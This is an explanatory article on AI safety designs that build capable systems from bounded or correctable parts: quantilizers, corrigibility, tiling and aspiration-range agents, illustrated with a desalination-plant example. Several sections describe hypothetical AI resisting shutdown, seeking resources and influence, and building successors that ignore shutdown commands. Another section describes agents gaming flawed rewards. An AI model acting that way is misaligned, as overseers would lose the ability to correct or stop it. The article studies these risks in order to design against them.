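# Building capable AI systems from bounded or correctable parts

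## What it means to build a capable system from limited parts

Building capable AI systems from bounded or correctable parts is an approach within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing harm its makers did not intend. Much of the field's older theory describes a powerful AI as a single agent pursuing one objective as hard as it can. This approach instead divides the work among connected parts that each do only a limited job, or that accept correction while they do it, so that together they can reach a goal too complicated for any one of them. Proposals differ in what they limit. Some cap how hard a part searches for the best option, and others cap how far ahead it plans. Some split the work into many short assignments, or let a part predict and advise but never act.

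Suppose a coastal city short of drinking water asks an AI system to deliver a desalination plant. Over several years, the system must choose a site, design the seawater intake and the outfall that returns leftover brine to the sea, obtain environmental and building permits, hire contractors, write the control software and supervise construction. No short list of instructions covers all of that, and much of it requires judgement about people, law and money. Yet each piece of the work, such as a drawing, a permit application or a delivery schedule, is a familiar and limited task.

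### One maximiser with a slightly wrong score

The simplest design gives the whole job to a *maximiser*, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score on its objective. The expected score is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This causes problems when the score differs slightly from what the city cares about. The following example uses invented numbers for five candidate sites, giving each site's real worth to the city and the score the system gives it.

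| Site | True value | Error in the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern headland | 80 | −5 | 75 |
| Harbour mouth | 70 | +2 | 72 |
| Southern beach | 60 | +5 | 65 |
| River estuary | 50 | −3 | 47 |
| Closed lagoon | 20 | +65 | 85 |

Four of the five scores are within five points of the true value. The lagoon's score is far too high, because the scoring formula is based on experience with open coasts and misses the damage that brine does where it cannot disperse. The maximiser therefore picks the lagoon, which is the worst of the five sites, with a true value of 20 points. A site chosen at random would have averaged 56. The search correctly found the highest score, but a high score can come from a high true value or a large error, and the search does not distinguish between them.

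This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How much harm follows depends on how the errors are distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the mildest case, in which the score X̂ equals the true value X plus independent noise Z. The average true value of an option with score x̂ is then roughly

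E[X | X̂ = x̂] ≈ E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise averages zero and has a quarter of the variance of the true value, an option's true value is about 0.8 times as far from average as its score. An option that scores 10 points above average is therefore worth about 8 points above average. The top-scoring option is still the best choice, even though it is probably worth less than its score.

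Rare, very large errors change this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a progression in which optimisation is useful while the goal has the heavier tail, becomes useless as the error's tail grows, and finally does more harm with every further step. The lagoon is a toy example of the harmful case. Experiments also give some sign of trouble beyond the mild case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true ("gold") reward did not rise steadily with the proxy, although the formula above implies that it should if the only error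 were independent, well-behaved noise.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another mechanism, in which a measure works well on typical options but fails on the extreme ones that only hard optimisation finds. A quantilizer is meant to avoid this by staying among typical options, picking at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted set of actions. But *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) argues that optimising a measure, "however weakly", raises the chance of missing the real target. If that is right, limiting optimisation can reduce the damage but not eliminate it, and somebody must still be able to notice when the system is pursuing the wrong target and stop it.

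### Resources and survival as means to almost any goal

A maximiser may have reason to prevent that. A *terminal* goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is one that it wants only because it serves another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals share many instrumental ones. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. The same holds for an agent whose goal is to build a desalination plant. It can't build anything after a shutdown, and if someone rewrites its objective, it will probably build something that doesn't serve its present goal. More money, computing power and influence over the permit office would all help it build the plant. The agent therefore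 has reason to seek these things and to avoid shutdown even if it has no terminal desire for wealth or survival.

A modest-sounding goal, such as building one plant, does not remove an agent's incentive to keep acting after the plant is built. An agent that maximises the probability of having built one can nearly always raise that probability a little further by inspecting the pumps again, hoarding spare parts or posting guards at the gate.

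Philosophers disagree about how much follows from the instrumental convergence argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that its defenders move without enough support from "power would help with many goals" to "agents will pursue power", and then to the much stronger claim that agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known theorems show that agents would pursue power on a catastrophic scale.

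*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the claim that agents will pursue power. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome, and represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing the utilities at random. Power is a convergent goal in this model, but without knowing something about the agent's goals, one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. In those cases the result doesn't predict what the agent will choose. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random desires, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Tarsney reads him as doubting that power is a convergent goal.

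The disagreement matters less than it might seem to someone designing a system out of parts. Tarsney's results assume a maximiser, and they predict most when the agent could gain great power. The argument is therefore weaker for a part that does not maximise or whose options never include much power. Thorstad's objection depends on the agent having other values weighty enough to restrain it, which a designer who suspects an error in the objective cannot take for granted.

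### Components, bounded tasks and composition

A *component* is one part of a larger AI system. It receives a task and returns a result, and it may be a trained model, an agent that takes actions, or an ordinary program. Its *overseer* is the person or system that assigns its work and may correct it. In the city's project, one component might draw the intake and another might model where the brine goes, with a human engineer or a coordinating component overseeing both.

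A *bounded task* has a stated result, a resource limit and an end time, after which nothing more is to be gained. "Produce an intake drawing that passes these twelve checks, with at most a hundred hours of computing, by Friday" is a bounded task if the component gains nothing from a thirteenth check or from still existing on Saturday. The condition that nothing more is to be gained matters most, because a maximiser with only a deadline could still spend the time before Friday collecting resources to make success slightly more certain.

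*Composition* means connecting components so that the outputs of some become inputs or instructions for others. It makes the approach useful, but it also causes much of the doubt about it. Suppose a hundred components each have authority to secure one parcel of land near the site, and a planning component assigns the parcels and pools the results. The system may end up controlling the whole shoreline even if every component keeps to its limit. *Paying the corrigibility tax*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the general worry about a system that chooses its actions by searching through possible future states of the world. According to the post, subsystems of human-level ability may be harmless when used singly, but they can be combined in a straightforward way into something more capable and likely more dangerous.

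Limiting a component and making it correctable are separate strategies, although a design may use both. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bounded AI might be viable* explains the difference by describing a bounded system as one not powerful enough to need full corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. A component that cannot do much harm before it reaches its time limit needs less corrigibility than one that manages a construction site for three years.

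### Corrigibility and its demand on successors

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, change or shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. The term's standard reference is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set at least these conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
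2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

In a system of many parts, a corrigible agent may create other agents only if they are corrigible too. Otherwise, an obedient agent could stop on command and leave a disobedient one running. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, starts or turns itself into. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) requires that an agent not construct sub-agents that no one can shut down and, separately, that any successor keep the shutdown behaviour itself.

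Soares and colleagues then narrow the problem to a single button to study it mathematically. They look for a utility function under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only sub-agents and successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise maximises its normal objective. They knew of no function that meets all of these requirements. They want an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers, and they reject the obvious patch of subtracting points for deception. An agent with such an incentive would search for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

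Soares and colleagues give an example that would fit the desalination project. An agent is about to start construction and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. Its designers have adjusted its utility function so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, which removes its reason to cause or prevent a press. But because the adjustment makes up for everything the agent would lose in a shutdown, it also loses nothing by building excavators that ignore the signal and keep digging after it stops. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not sacrifice any of its normal objective, however little, to make those machines halt.

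They trace this to a tension between requiring that successors obey and requiring that the agent otherwise pursue its normal objective. Building safe machinery takes time and effort, and somebody has to decide how much to devote to it. An agent told to do so "at all costs" could pour resources into repeatedly verifying that it would shut down if asked.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, calls the requirement on successors "corrigible progeny" and takes the pessimistic result further. He argues that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all the shutdown requirements across a class of environments that contain an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophic states that the reward wrongly counts as good. He proposes keeping several objectives separate and ranking them strictly. He also shows that corrigibility and benefit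 are logically independent, so an agent can defer to its overseers perfectly and still leave them worse off on average. The city could therefore stop and change a corrigible system, but it would still have to notice when to do so.

### Two meanings of tiling

The requirement on successors is an instance of a broader topic that researchers call *tiling*. The term can be confused with replication, because tiling a surface means covering it with copies of one piece. Replication means running many copies of a component side by side, such as a thousand copies of the same document checker. It concerns how many components run at once and whether their errors coincide.

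In the theory of agents, *tiling* means that a property persists when an agent builds or approves further agents, generation after generation. This usage comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which modelled agents that approve the construction of agents highly similar to themselves, including in their goals. If an agent must prove its actions safe before taking them, a problem in mathematical logic called the Löbian obstacle makes this approval difficult. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines more generally when agents maintain their properties over time, and sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

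Running a thousand copies of the document checker may involve no tiling in this technical sense, because none of the copies builds anything. The question of tiling does arise for a single agent that rewrites its own code every night, even if it is never copied. If each rewrite slightly loosens a spending limit, the first version's good behaviour is little evidence that the hundredth will behave well.

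### Four questions for judging a design

A proposal for building the plant out of limited parts has to answer four questions.

1. Does each part stay within its limits? The component that drafts the permit application should not start lobbying the officials who will read it.
2. Does the combination stay within limits as well? A hundred small land purchases can add up to control of a coastline, and there are arguments that corrigible parts need not form a corrigible whole.
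3. Do the successors? The excavator software has to obey a shutdown command as reliably as the agent that wrote it.
4. Can the system still do the complicated job? A collection of parts that never oversteps and never delivers water has not solved the city's problem.

A design can do well on some of these and badly on others, and the last one tends to conflict with the rest. *Paying the corrigibility tax* concludes that corrigibility might be straightforward to add to practical systems, but that the result would be much less capable than the unmodified version. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly concludes that technical proposals for agents that accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" on performance. He adds that whether this tax is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and that existing arguments and experiments do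 not settle this for the catastrophic cases. The city faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If the safe version of the system takes fifteen years to build the plant and the risky version takes four, officials with empty reservoirs will be strongly tempted to choose the risky one.

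## Choosing a good-enough action instead of the best one

The maximiser in the desalination example chose the lagoon because it looked for the highest score, which a large error had produced. An obvious remedy is to use a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any action whose expected score passes a threshold. If its job is to obtain a building permit with at least a 90% chance of success, it doesn't need to look for a plan with a 99.9% chance.

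A satisficer is defined only by the threshold its plan must meet. Filing a complete application on time may pass. So may filing the application and bribing an official, buying the neighbouring properties so that nobody is left to object, or building a maximiser and handing it the job. The plan a maximiser would choose also passes, because the highest-scoring plan meets any threshold that some plan can meet. The threshold doesn't measure effort, money or side effects, so a satisficer won't necessarily do the minimum required, though people tend to picture it that way. The definition therefore leaves a very wide range of behaviour open, and which passing plan the satisficer carries out may depend on something as accidental as the order in which it considers them.

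Capping the score does not help much either. An agent that maximises a capped score still maximises its chance of reaching the cap, which is why the goal of building one plant led the agent to post guards at the gate. Somebody has to specify which of the actions that reach the cap are acceptable. A designer could do this by giving the agent a range of acceptable outcomes, called an aspiration set, or a description of normal actions. The quantilizer uses the second method.

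### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, presents the idea as a way to make satisficing precise. The agent works in four steps.

1. It starts from a *base distribution*, written γ, which gives every available action a probability. This might be the probability that a competent human would take the action.
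2. It ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of q.
4. It draws one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

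To apply this to the five sites from the earlier example, suppose that engineers facing such a choice pick the northern headland 20% of the time, the harbour mouth 30%, the southern beach 30%, the river estuary 18% and the closed lagoon 2% (these numbers are also invented). The score still ranks the lagoon first and the headland second.

| q | Chance of choosing the lagoon | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
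| 1 (copying the engineers) | 2% | 64.4 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 74.0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 56.0 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 20.0 |

At q = 0.2 the quantilizer does better than the engineers and far better than the maximiser. At q = 0.02 it is identical to the maximiser. The designer can't find the best q from the scores, because that requires the true values, which the designer doesn't have.

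The result here depends mostly on the engineers' habits. If the base distribution gave each site a 20% chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would choose the lagoon every time. With q = 0.4 it would average 50, less than the average of 56 from picking one of the five sites at random.

### The bound on expected harm

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. An action inside the top fraction has its base probability divided by q. The action on the boundary may get somewhat less, and everything below it gets zero. So for every action

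Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does, with zero as the lowest possible value. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = E_γ[c] / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most a hundred times. The derivation doesn't use the score, so the bound holds no matter how wrong the score is. The designer also doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

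Taylor also showed that no other rule gets a higher expected score while keeping this bound for every possible pattern of harm. A rule that gave any action more than 1/q times its base probability would break the bound if all the harm lay in that action, so a safe rule must keep every action at or below that cap. Quantilizing gets the highest expected score within these caps because it starts with the top-ranked action and works down, giving each action as much probability as its cap allows.

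The bound is useful only if the base distribution is already quite safe. If engineers cause a serious accident in one project out of fifty, a bound of a hundred times that risk is 2, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The agent must also be able to draw from the base distribution or a close approximation to it. A designer who has only a few thousand recorded human choices knows little about actions that people take one time in a million.

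A subtler condition concerns benefits that the score misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the explicit reward U, which the agent receives, and a hidden part I, which nobody wrote down. The human demonstrations count as adequate if the hidden part averages no worse than −k across them. If the hidden part can only be negative or zero, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

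E_Q[U] − k/q.

If the hidden part can be very good as well as very bad, this guarantee disappears. Suppose engineers sometimes route a pipe the long way round to protect a village's well, and sometimes cut a corner and poison one. These benefits and harms may cancel out on average. But a quantilizer that scores plans by cost ranks the long routes low, so it discards the hidden benefits and keeps the hidden harms. Carey proves that in this case only plain imitation of the engineers has a guarantee. When hidden gains are unlimited but hidden losses have a floor, either imitation or outright maximising has a better guarantee than anything in between.

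### What happens over many choices

The bound covers only one draw, but a component that works on the plant for three years makes thousands of draws. MIRI's announcement lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses Taylor found.

Suppose that q = 0.01, that a plan consists of three successive choices, and that an engineer who follows the base distribution throughout causes a disaster in one plan out of a million. If the agent quantilizes once, over complete plans, the probability of disaster is at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. If it quantilizes each choice separately, every choice can make a given action 100 times as likely, so a given sequence of three can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. The bound is then 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at most 1.

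This worst case is easy to construct. Suppose a brine spill happens only if the salinity sensor is bypassed, the discharge valve is fully open and the alarm is silenced. Engineers choose each of these settings 1% of the time, independently, so all three coincide in one in a million plans. Each setting also saves a little money, and the agent scores its choices by cost. The dangerous setting is then the top 1% of options for each choice, so the agent is certain to choose all three, even though no single choice would have alarmed an inspector.

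The bound is much lower if each choice has a base risk of at most one in a million, whatever came before. Each quantilized choice then adds at most one in 10,000, and the three together add at most three in 10,000. In general, with n choices, a base risk r for the whole plan gives a bound of r/qⁿ, whereas a base risk r for each choice in every possible situation gives n·r/q. The spill example doesn't meet the per-choice condition, because once the sensor is off and the valve is open, the engineer's next choice has a 1% chance of causing the spill.

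Quantilizing whole plans keeps the risk bound from growing exponentially with the number of choices, but the longer the plan, the less the agent can optimize each choice. An agent allowed a total risk factor of 100 could spread it over three choices by drawing each from the top 21.5%, since 0.215³ is about 0.01. Over a hundred choices, it would have to draw each from about the top 95.5%, which is little more than copying people. The same arithmetic applies when a hundred components quantilize one choice each. Their bounds add rather than multiply only if each component's base risk stays low regardless of what the other ninety-nine have done.

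### Tests in games and on flawed scores

Carey also ran the main early experiments, in three games where the explicit reward differed from the real aim. In a version of Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but was rewarded for being far to the right. In a version of Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward and stay up, but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent was rewarded with the ordinary game score, but the real aim included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounced there indefinitely.

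Carey collected 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked the runs by explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. Carey then compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs, and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the explicit reward.

The maximising agents all exploited the reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than these agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey therefore overstates the result in the abstract by describing quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these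 tasks. The results also fit awkwardly with the theory, because the method did not work best in Video Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey suggests that practice may depart from theory because the agents had only samples from the base distribution and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer.

These are small systems from 2019. Since then, a method similar to the quantilizer has become very common in work on language models. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

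Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses an exact toy model to calculate what best-of-n and other methods do with two flawed scores. The toy model has only five possible outputs and does not include a language model.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
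| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.3085. Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Best-of-n with score A raises the true reward to about 0.680 at eight draws, but with more draws it selects the overrated outputs more often. The true reward is about 0.29 at a hundred draws, which is below the base, and it falls towards 0.100 with more draws. Score B overrates a, the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n with score B lowers the true reward because it favours a. Even a method that could shift the distribution only along one line and by a limited amount ended with a true reward of about 0.042, while its score rose to 0.870.

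A quantilizer protects against errors that are rare in the base distribution, but it can make a common error every time. Wahi does not include a quantilizer, but the figures in the table are enough to calculate how one would perform. With q = 0.2, a quantilizer using score A draws from c, d and e and averages 0.7925, which is better than best-of-n at its peak. Using score B, it always chooses a and gets zero. The theorem holds in both cases, but under score B it guarantees nothing, because half of what the base distribution produces is already worthless.

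Wahi gives another example against using distance from the base to measure danger. Three outputs are equally likely at first and equally worthless, but the score overrates one of them, so the average overestimate starts at 1/3. A large shift of probability away from the overrated output never raises the average overestimate above 1/3, while a shift towards it raises the average to 0.4, despite being only about a twentieth as large by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

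Developers usually limit optimisation in language-model training by penalising that same measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the trained model and the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the loss from training on a flawed reward grows as the reward's error grows and as the penalty weakens. The penalty has a similar role to q, but unlike a quantilizer, it sets no fixed cap on how much more likely each action can become. The ideal penalised model multiplies the base probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, so a badly overrated answer can become much more likely.

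In their tests on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the highest reward that any method could reach for a given KL divergence, while two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. This suggests that limiting optimisation by simple sampling sacrifices little reward. But the result only concerns how efficiently a method raises the reward, and a method would still go wrong if the reward had errors like those in score B.

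### The comparison with a maximiser that sends a few bits

One criticism of quantilizing is that it amounts to an old and unpopular safety measure, restricting a powerful maximiser's output to a short message. Some researchers once considered this measure but largely gave up on it because a clever enough agent might do damage with very little output. According to the criticism, a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ scores about as well as a maximiser whose chosen strategy must fit into n bits, so anyone who distrusts the maximiser should distrust the quantilizer too. For q = 0.01, n is between six and seven.

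A quantilizer and a maximiser limited to short descriptions can each do about as well as the other. Suppose someone lists strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ will fall in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first such strategy will usually appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Stating its position takes roughly n bits, so a maximiser with slightly more than n bits can do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, as a random choice of computer programs would. The best strategy with an n-bit description then has a base probability of 1/2ⁿ, up to a constant factor, so a quantilizer with a somewhat smaller q will do at least as well as that strategy.

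However, the equivalence applies only to scores, and the case for quantilizers is that they limit harm. A maximiser that can use its bits in any way puts all its probability on one strategy, which may be one that no human would ever choose, so the harm people normally do places no bound on the harm it could do. If its bits can only select an entry from a list of fresh draws from a trusted distribution, it is doing best-of-n selection and has the same cap on harm. The restriction to a few bits therefore does not provide the safety in either design.

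Extending the argument about short strategies to quantilizers also requires an unusual base distribution. A random program might well contain compact instructions for something terrible. But a distribution over what engineers do when they file permits assigns a probability close to zero to "walk to a computer and type in this unfamiliar program", and the probability is still small after dividing by q. The criticism does succeed against a quantilizer whose base distribution is a broad mixture of all possible programs. It also shows roughly how little optimisation a cautious q permits. Picking the best of a hundred ordinary permit applications is useful, but it won't produce a new theory of membrane chemistry if ordinary engineers almost never produce one.

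### Power-seeking without maximising

Milder optimisation might also fail to remove the instrumental incentives that make maximisers dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that power-seeking tendencies previously proved for optimal agents extend to many decision rules that do not fully optimise, including satisficing and quantilizing.

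Their introductory example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a different set of goals. A maximiser chooses survival under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require it.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two of six cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, so it survives half the time. It is never more likely to die than to live. An agent that minimises its score has the same overall tendency to survive as the maximiser, since it also has two ways to live and one to die.

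The general result depends on a property called *retargetability*. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, rearranging its goals can make it favour B. If there are always n distinct rearrangements that do this, then among all rearrangements of any given goals, at least n times as many make the rule favour B as make it favour A. Outcomes that keep options open tend to belong to the larger set, and in this sense the rule tends to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since people can direct a useful general method towards many ends.

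Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about quantilizers assumes a *uniform* base distribution, in which every option is equally likely before ranking. A uniform distribution contains no information about which actions are normal, and the lagoon example showed that a quantilizer offers little without that information. With a base distribution taken from human behaviour, rearranging the goals can't change the agent's behaviour very much. If engineers would try to take over the permit office with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will try it with a probability of at most one in 10,000 in a single choice, whatever its goals are. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not cover decision rules that are not retargetable.

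The word "tend" refers to a count over rearranged goals, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling values among outcomes. A rule that ignores the goal and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, because more of the outcomes lie on the right. Turner and Tadepalli say explicitly that they have not proved that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. Staying alive in a maze is also very different from the catastrophic power-seeking that Thorstad questions.

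The theorem still shows that an agent does not become safe merely by trying less hard. A satisficer that picks with equal probability among all the plans above its threshold has no reason to avoid those that gather resources, and there may be many of them. To rule them out, the designer needs a base distribution in which such plans are rare, but a quantilizer will also hardly ever choose an excellent, harmless plan that is just as rare.

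## Giving components target ranges and passing them down to subtasks

A quantilizer depends on a trustworthy record of what people normally do. A designer without such a record can instead specify acceptable results as a range with upper and lower limits. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents around such ranges. For example, the project would tell a powerful AI system that manages the climate to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP.

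Unlike a satisficer, an agent with a target of 50 to 60 spare filters will not accept 50,000. It also doesn't prefer higher numbers within that range.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete version of the design. Its agent plans with a *world model*, a component that predicts the results of actions but does not act. Each step of a task changes some measured quantities, and these changes add up to the *total* over the whole task. The aspiration set is a range of expected totals, and it must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

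One of their examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a cost of c, the aspiration set is

{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}.

The shape of the set determines how much money the agent may trade for how much fruit, so the agent never has to combine the three quantities into a single score.

### How a range passes from one step to the next

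The algorithm first works backwards from the end of the task to find which totals are possible, then works forwards as the agent acts.

1. For every state, the agent computes the *feasible* totals, meaning the expected totals that it could still add from there. At the end of the task this is zero. For an action, it averages the feasible totals of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the change that the step itself brings. A state's feasible totals are all those that some mix of its actions can reach.
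2. In its current state, the agent gives each candidate action a range of its own. This range is a copy of the current range, shifted until it is feasible after that action and narrowed if it doesn't fit.
3. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that their ranges average out to something inside the current range.
4. It draws one action, carries it out and observes the next state.
5. It gives that state a feasible range too. The ranges for all possible next states, plus the changes on the way there, must average out to something inside the action's range. The agent then returns to step 2.

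Suppose a purchasing component must give the desalination plant an expected stock of 55 to 65 spare filters (the numbers are invented). Today it can place either a small order of 30 filters or a large order of 70. Tomorrow the supplier's warehouse will be either full or low, with equal probability. The component can then buy up to 24 more filters if the warehouse is full and up to 16 more if it is low.

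Tomorrow's feasible ranges, 0–24 and 0–16, average to 0–20. The small order can therefore lead to an expected stock of 30–50, and the large order to 70–90. Neither range reaches the target of 55–65, so the component shifts the target down to 40–50 for the small order and up to 70–80 for the large one. If it chooses each order with probability one half, the two shifted targets average to the original 55–65.

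Suppose the component draws the large order. The middle of that order's range is 75, a quarter of the way up from 70 to 90. Tomorrow the component aims a quarter of the way up whatever range is then feasible, which means aiming for 6 more filters if the warehouse is full and 4 if it is low. Around that number it places a range ten filters wide, or narrower if ten won't fit. The small order works the same way, except that its middle is three quarters of the way up.

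| Order | Warehouse | Feasible purchase tomorrow | Range passed on | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (30) | Full | 0–24 | 13–23 | 43–53 |
| Small (30) | Low | 0–16 | 8–16 | 38–46 |
| Large (70) | Full | 0–24 | 1–11 | 71–81 |
| Large (70) | Low | 0–16 | 0–8 | 70–78 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, and the final stocks average to 55.5–64.5. This is inside the target and slightly narrower because two of the ranges had to shrink.

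The same reasoning proves the general result. Expected values add up from step to step, and at every step the average of the ranges the agent passes on lies inside the range it received. Induction from the last step back to the first therefore shows that the expected total for the whole task lies in the original aspiration set. The agent never reaches a state with a range it cannot meet, because it passes on only feasible ranges.

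The agent can miss its target if it updates the target simply by subtracting what it has already received. Suppose the target is an average total of exactly 10, and the first step brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After a 15, the agent still needs −5, and if it can't give anything back, it finishes with 15. After a 1, it collects 9 more and finishes with 10. The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to settle for a total of 5 after the poor start, which requires keeping track of what was feasible in the other branch.

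### Reference policies for several quantities

With one quantity, the feasible totals form an interval. The lower end is the expected total under the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that minimises the quantity throughout, and the upper end is the expected total under the policy that maximises it. With several quantities, the feasible totals form a solid that may have a great many corners, so computing with the whole solid in every state would be slow.

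Dima and colleagues replace it with a *simplex*, the simplest solid with a given number of dimensions. This is an interval for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. For d quantities they choose d + 1 *reference policies*, whose expected totals are the corners of the simplex. Every point of the simplex is feasible, because an agent could reach it by picking a reference policy at random at the start and following that policy to the end.

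The agent normally uses the reference policies as markers. Each state and each action has a simplex with one corner per policy, so the agent can map a point from one simplex to the next by matching the corners for the same policy. In the filter example, "a quarter of the way up" describes a point in a simplex with two corners, which the agent maps in this way.

A simplex leaves out some feasible outcomes, so the agent loses some options. But for any feasible target, some set of reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps it. Dima and colleagues look for such a set by trying policies in one direction after another. In 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities d from one to eight, they had to try fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average. They haven't proved that this holds generally, and the simulated tasks were random trees of ten steps with two actions at each step. Once the agent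 has its reference policies, the computation for each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states.

To find the ends of an interval, the agent must work out what a maximiser and a minimiser would do. A target near either end makes it behave much like one of them. A designer can choose more moderate reference policies instead, which keeps the agent away from the extremes but makes fewer targets reachable.

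### Using the remaining freedom for safety

A maximiser usually has one best plan or a few equally good ones, but very many plans can satisfy a target range. In SatisfIA, the agent is meant to use that freedom to choose a safe plan.

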